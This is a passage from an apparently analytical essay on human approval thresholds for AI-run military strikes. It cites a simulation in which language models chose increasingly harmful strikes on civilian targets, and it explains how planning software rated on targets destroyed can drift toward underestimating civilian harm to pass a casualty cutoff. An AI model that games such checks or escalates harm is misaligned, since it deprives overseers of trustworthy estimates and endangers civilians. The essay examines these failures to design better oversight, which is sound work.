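|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any strike on a civilian target | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 | About 2 in 3 |
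| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 23 | 22 | 37 |

All three models chose increasingly harmful strikes as the crisis went on. Across the models, the average casualty value of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one decision per model would not have shown this increase.

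The models were also inconsistent from run to run. GPT-4o attacked no civilian targets in about two-thirds of its runs, but averaged between four and five such attacks in the rest. Moving the crisis from the South China Sea to Eastern Europe or the Middle East made little difference to attacks on civilian targets, so most of this variation seems to have come from chance and how each crisis developed. An army that tested the model only a few times could easily have seen no attacks on civilian targets.

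With these values, a casualty cutoff of 30 would have referred every attack on a purely civilian target, because the lowest value for such a target was 64. It would have referred none of the dual-use strikes, which made up about 90% of the strikes with a casualty value. But the cutoff works this well only because Drinkall set the values. A model that produced its own estimates could give a crowded hospital a value of 10, which is below the cutoff.

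The simulation is weak evidence of how often a real system would propose such attacks. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the casualty values do not account for the time of day or how many people live nearby. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and armed forces may use specially trained versions. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether officers given the same list would have done better.

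Drinkall contrasts this method with a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave language models openly unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. A model could refuse every such order and still choose increasingly harmful targets when nobody tells it what to attack.

### Experiments that vary the approver's rank or the cutoff

None of these experiments varied the approver's rank or the casualty cutoff, and it is unclear whether any published experiment has. Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks in a sample of mostly experienced officers, and calls for more research on rank and on the level at which people make decisions.

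Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could give officers the same file, with an estimate of 4 civilian casualties, and tell half that their cutoff is 5 and half that it is 20. The target and the expected harm would be identical, so the approval rate should be too. If officers with the higher cutoff approved more often, that would support critics who say officers come to treat the cutoff as an allowance.

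To test whether rank affects how many errors officers catch, researchers could plant errors in a set of files, such as an outdated photograph or a miscounted household, and assign the files at random to colonels and generals. They could also give some of the colonels an extra hour or a second source of intelligence. If those colonels caught as many errors as the generals did, an army could get the same protection against errors without sending the file up the chain of command.

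## Whether approval levels tied to expected harm could govern AI-run forces

Suppose a military lets AI systems run most of an air campaign. The systems find targets, choose weapons, estimate civilian casualties and send armed drones. If the estimate for a strike is 5 or less, the drones attack without human approval. Above 5, a named general must approve the strike first, and above 20, the defence minister must.

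In the AI-run force, the casualty cutoff determines whether any human judges a strike, rather than which human does. When a US commander had a cutoff of 5, an officer still approved the strikes below it, a lawyer could object, and a pilot could refuse to release the bomb, as some pilots did with Talon Anvil. In the AI-run force, no human does any of this for strikes below the cutoff.

Setting casualty limits in advance for AI-run forces fits awkwardly with the rule of proportionality, which depends on the judgement of a reasonable commander. Under the proposal, a person would make that judgement for a whole class of strikes, for example that destroying a rocket launcher is worth up to 5 civilian casualties. This could work if the targets in a class are similar. It works less well for "command posts", which range from an army headquarters to a room with a radio, so the limit would have to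 vary with the value of the target.

### The case for a harm limit

An AI-run force could propose far more strikes than people could study. If it proposes 1,000 a day, and ten officers each have ten hours to review them, every strike gets six minutes. But if only 60 exceed the limit and the officers review only those, each gets 100 minutes, long enough to order a new image or call someone who knows the district.

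Those 60 strikes could account for most of the expected harm. If they averaged 15 expected casualties each and the other 940 averaged 0.5, the officers would review 6% of the strikes but about two-thirds of the expected casualties (900 of 1,370). Reviewing 60 strikes picked at random would cover only about 6% of the expected casualties.

A government can also set the limit before a war, when there is time to debate it, and software will apply the same limit throughout the war. Inspectors can check the logs afterwards, which should name the person who approved each strike above the limit. This is much easier than checking whether someone used "appropriate judgement".

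Some armed forces already tie approval levels to expected civilian harm. In an experiment with a replica targeting system, Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the AI when the expected harm was high. A limit on the expected harm an AI could approve by itself would therefore send people the decisions on which they seem to be most careful.

An alternative is to require a human to approve every strike, but at 1,000 strikes a day, each one may get very little review. Some officers in Gaza described approvals that took seconds.

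### When the planning system also estimates the harm

If a military rates its planning software by the number of targets destroyed, and every estimate above 5 civilian casualties causes a delay, the software will tend to produce plans with low estimates. Many of those plans will be safer because they use a smaller bomb or strike when fewer people are nearby. Others will have estimates that are too low. This can happen even if nobody designs the software to deceive, because choosing low estimates from many versions of the same strike also favors estimates that are low by mistake.

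If every version of a strike would kill 6 civilians, and the estimate for each version is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8, a planner who tries one version has a one in three chance of getting a 4, which is below the cutoff. Software that tries ten versions has a 98% chance of getting at least one (1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). The real figure would be lower, since all ten estimates would start from the same count of residents and share its errors. But a cutoff already tends to select underestimates, and trying more versions makes this worse.

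A second system could estimate the harm again after the planner chooses a version. If its errors are independent of the planner's, the strike in the example has a one-in-three chance of passing the second check, however many versions the planner tried. Human staffs seldom have time to estimate everything twice, but running a second program takes few extra resources.

It is hard to keep the two systems independent. Programs from different companies will make the same mistake if both infer who is at home from the same phone records. If the planner can test draft plans on the second estimator, it can also find that estimator's errors. The planner should therefore receive only one estimate, for the final plan.

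### Two hundred small strikes a day

Now take a force that makes 200 strikes a day, each expected to kill 2 civilians, with a cutoff of 5 for each strike. Every strike is well below the cutoff, so the system never has to ask anyone:

200 strikes × 2 deaths = 400 expected deaths a day

After a month, the expected toll is about 12,000 and no human has approved any strike, even though the cutoff has worked as its designers intended.

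Under a daily cap of 100 expected deaths, the force could make 50 strikes at two expected deaths each before the system had to refer the next one to a human. If the strikes were evenly spaced, about one every seven minutes, the force would reach the cap after six hours. Somebody would then have to decide whether to allow the other 150 strikes. Israel removed a daily limit of this general kind in October 2023.

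The law judges each attack separately, so a proportionate strike doesn't become unlawful because 50 others came first. Commanders could raise this as an objection to the cap, but the cap would still allow the 51st strike once a person had looked at the total and taken responsibility for adding to it.

How much the cap restrains the force depends on whoever can raise it. Gersten recalled that his superior never refused his requests to exceed the cutoff. If a general raises the cap every morning, the force will still kill 400 people a day, though there will at least be a record of who allowed it.

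### Dangers that a casualty count leaves out

An attack can start a war without killing a civilian. For example, a strike on an unstaffed radar on a remote coast has a casualty estimate of zero. But if a nuclear-armed state uses that radar to detect incoming missiles, its government may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. If the approval rules limited only expected casualties, an AI system could destroy the radar without human approval.

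The limit would also do little to prevent a seizure of power. In September 2006, the Thai army overthrew an elected government with no reported casualties. A small group that controlled an AI-run force could take over the parliament, the broadcaster and the telephone exchanges at night, each with a casualty estimate of zero. Coups sometimes fail because soldiers refuse to take part, but armed drones would follow orders unless someone had designed them to refuse.

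The US review of sensitive targets is a partial answer, but it relies on someone noticing that a target is sensitive. For an AI-run force, it would be safer to list what the system may attack on its own, such as rocket launchers inside a marked area, and refer everything else to a human. A human would then review even the targets that nobody had thought about.

Lawmakers can also bar AI from some decisions outright. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

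A list doesn't help if the person who approves exceptions to it is leading the coup. For operations inside a country, the approvers would have to include people the head of government can't dismiss, such as judges or leaders of the legislature. Getting their approval would be slow, perhaps too slow during an invasion. An exception for fighting invaders would solve that problem, but coup leaders could exploit it by claiming that their opponents were foreign agents.

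### Self-defence at machine speed

When a missile is seconds from a ship, there is no time to seek approval, so any workable system must let some weapons fire without it. This exception could come to cover most decisions, as it apparently did at Talon Anvil, where about 80% of sorties counted as self-defence. If the same share of the 200 daily strikes fell outside the cap, only 40 would count towards it, with 80 expected deaths. The force would never reach the cap of 100, and it would again kill 400 people a day without needing approval.

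Drones make it easy to claim self-defence. A drone over an enemy-held town will attract fire, and if it is allowed to shoot back at the people below, commanders can create grounds for self-defence strikes by flying more drones over towns.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains a narrower version of the exception. It exempts certain defensive weapons from a senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass. These weapons may defend bases, ships and vehicles, but an operator must supervise them and they may target only equipment. The exemption would cover a gun that shoots down incoming missiles but not a drone that attacks the crew who launched them.

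An AI-run force could use a similar boundary: its systems could shoot down anything flying at them but would need approval before firing at people or occupied buildings. Losing a drone costs only money, so a drone that can't defend itself within these limits can withdraw or be lost. When soldiers are in danger, one of them can usually request the strike, as ground troops do today, so a human is involved even if the request doesn't go to a general.

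The enemy would learn to exploit this by firing at drones from crowded streets. The force might then lose many drones or have to avoid those streets. Some commanders would find that unacceptable, particularly if the drones were protecting a town from rockets.

Counting self-defence strikes towards the daily cap would not be enough by itself. The system would alert a human after the 50th strike, but if self-defence still needed no approval, about 120 more such strikes would follow that day. To prevent them, the person alerted must be able to order the drones away from the town.

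### What the approver knows

A general who receives a referral from an AI system starts with the system's identification of the target, its choice of images and its estimate of civilian harm. If the file is wrong or incomplete, she is in the same position as the Dutch officer who reviewed the Hawija strike, but she might not be able to phone an analyst who has watched the target for a week.

The general who approves strikes may also be short of time. After the force in the example reaches its cap, 150 strikes a day need approval. If one general has ten hours a day to review them, she can spend an average of four minutes on each.

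Human approval is a stronger check if the approvers have their own sources of information. They could have a small staff outside the planning organization, a few drones under their own control, and the right to demand a new photograph. Another AI system could prepare the case against each strike by listing the planner's assumptions and the age of its newest image. Such a system helps only if someone has to answer the objections before the strike goes ahead, as the reports of bypassed warnings at Minab suggest.

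The military could also test approvers by mixing files with planted errors into the ones they review. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. If a general approves 17 of 20 faulty files, the military learns that her review catches few errors, and learns it before a real mistake kills anyone. The software would have to make it impossible for an approved test file to trigger a strike.

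### Five rules for an AI-run force

Taken together, the objections suggest that a cutoff for single strikes would need at least five additional rules:

1. A separate system, under a different office from the planners, identifies the target again and estimates the harm. The higher of the two estimates counts.
2. Limits apply to the total expected harm in any 24 hours, in each district and over the whole campaign.
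3. The system may act alone only against listed types of target, in a marked area and for a fixed period.
4. If nobody answers a request for approval, the strike does not happen.
5. Investigators check a random sample of strikes, including those below every limit, and correct the estimates accordingly.

The second system has to identify the target again because, by McNeal's figures, failed identification caused 70% of the incidents that harmed civilians.

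The total should cover any 24-hour period because a cap that resets at midnight would allow 50 strikes just before midnight and another 50 just after. Planners could also get around the cutoff by dividing a strike. An attack on a block of flats with an estimate of 8 could become two attacks, one on each half of the block, each with an estimate of 4. Strikes close together in place and time should therefore count as one.

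The fourth rule matters most when reviewers are overloaded. If six officers can each review 20 strikes a day, they can handle 120 of the 150 referrals in the example. If silence counts as approval, the other 30 strikes go ahead unreviewed, and faster planning software would increase that number without anyone changing the rules. If silence counts as refusal, those 30 lapse, and the commander has to find more reviewers or propose fewer strikes.

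Refusal by default would give the enemy a reason to jam communications, since jamming would stop every strike above the limits. A government could reduce this problem without ever giving the software authority to approve strikes, by naming deputies closer to the fighting who take over that authority.

The large number of strikes makes the fifth rule easier to apply. Suppose investigators visit the sites of 64 randomly chosen strikes, each estimated to kill 2 civilians, and find that the strikes killed 5 on average. If the standard deviation of the death toll is 4, the margin of error on that average is about 1 (2 × 4/√64), so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The system should then treat an estimate of 2 as 5, and the force will reach its cap of 100 after 20 such strikes instead of 50. Without the correction, the 50 strikes allowed by the cap would kill about 250 civilians.

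Finding out how many people died is harder than doing the arithmetic, especially in enemy territory. A cautious government could set a lower cutoff for expected harm where nobody can check the death toll, but that would restrict the force most where it is fighting hardest.

All five rules slow the force down or cost money. A government that expects its enemy to do without them will be tempted to do the same.

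### US policy on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, but it sets no number of expected casualties above which a person must decide on a strike. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. They approve the type of weapon, not each strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

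In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is less strict. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it gives officials a way to approve such weapons.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it might not cover software that finds targets, estimates casualties and recommends strikes, even if a person only confirms the recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat this chain of software as a weapon system. That would matter a great deal for a harm limit, because the limit would apply in the planning software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,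 prefers to update the existing definitions, but also finds that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Checks against outcomes would fit that definition, but so would a system that lets people intervene only after the first strikes.

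US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rapid update could put US troops and their allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement.

The Senate committee finished its draft bill at about the same time. The draft would write the Pentagon's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that standard requires. The table compares both texts with the five rules.

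| Rule | Department of Defense directive, 2023 | Senate draft, 2026, as the Arms Control Association describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate of harm | None | None mentioned |
| Limit on total harm | None | None mentioned |
| Limits other than casualties | Time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions | No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons |
| Refusal by default | Weapon must stop or ask the operator if it can't stay within those limits | Ways to intervene, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
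| Checks against outcomes | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Records of how systems select targets, and a register of failures and near misses |

The Senate draft's records and register could be used to regularly compare estimates with results. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them. The draft's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the final law.

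The Pentagon is creating a headquarters for AI-run forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported in September that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of its highest-level headquarters. Two months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. If the new command gets control over operations, it could apply one cumulative limit to all its forces. If separate commands had separate caps, each could stay within its own while the combined total kept rising.

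### AI companies' terms for military use

AI companies can also restrict what their models do in war, but the US government has been trying to end that. The Arms Control Association reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon moved to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

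Trump's June memorandum goes further by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

There is a good argument for "any lawful use" terms, because most people would rather have an elected government than a company hold the power to switch off a country's weapons during a war. But if that government turned the force on its own citizens, a supplier's refusal would be one of the few checks from outside the chain of command. "Any lawful use" terms provide no such check beyond the law, and they set no numerical limit on expected harm.

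An AI company would struggle to enforce a harm limit because it usually can't see classified strikes. Its terms of use are better suited to banning a whole category of use. The White House wants agencies to use models from several companies, which could make it easier to set up a second, separate estimator of expected harm.

### Agreements between states

In November 2026, the United States and China reached an understanding that a human should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The public account comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him from a television interview. He described the understanding in two ways, saying that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous "for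 major military actions".

If the understanding covers any military decision, the force that makes 200 strikes a day must involve a person in all of them. If it covers only major actions, it may be enough for a president to order the campaign and leave the rest to the software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. "Involved" is also vague and could mean anything from a long review to a click.

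An earlier agreement between China and the US may be more useful for preventing escalation. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system destroyed the wrong radar, a quick call could help persuade the other side that nobody had ordered the attack.

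A treaty that covers more countries is still years away. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Most states favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). It could do so alone because the 128 countries in the underlying convention decide by consensus.

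The negotiators also have to define the weapons they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. If the definition covers only weapons that fire without human approval, a government could sign the accord and still let software choose every target, as long as someone clicked to confirm each strike.
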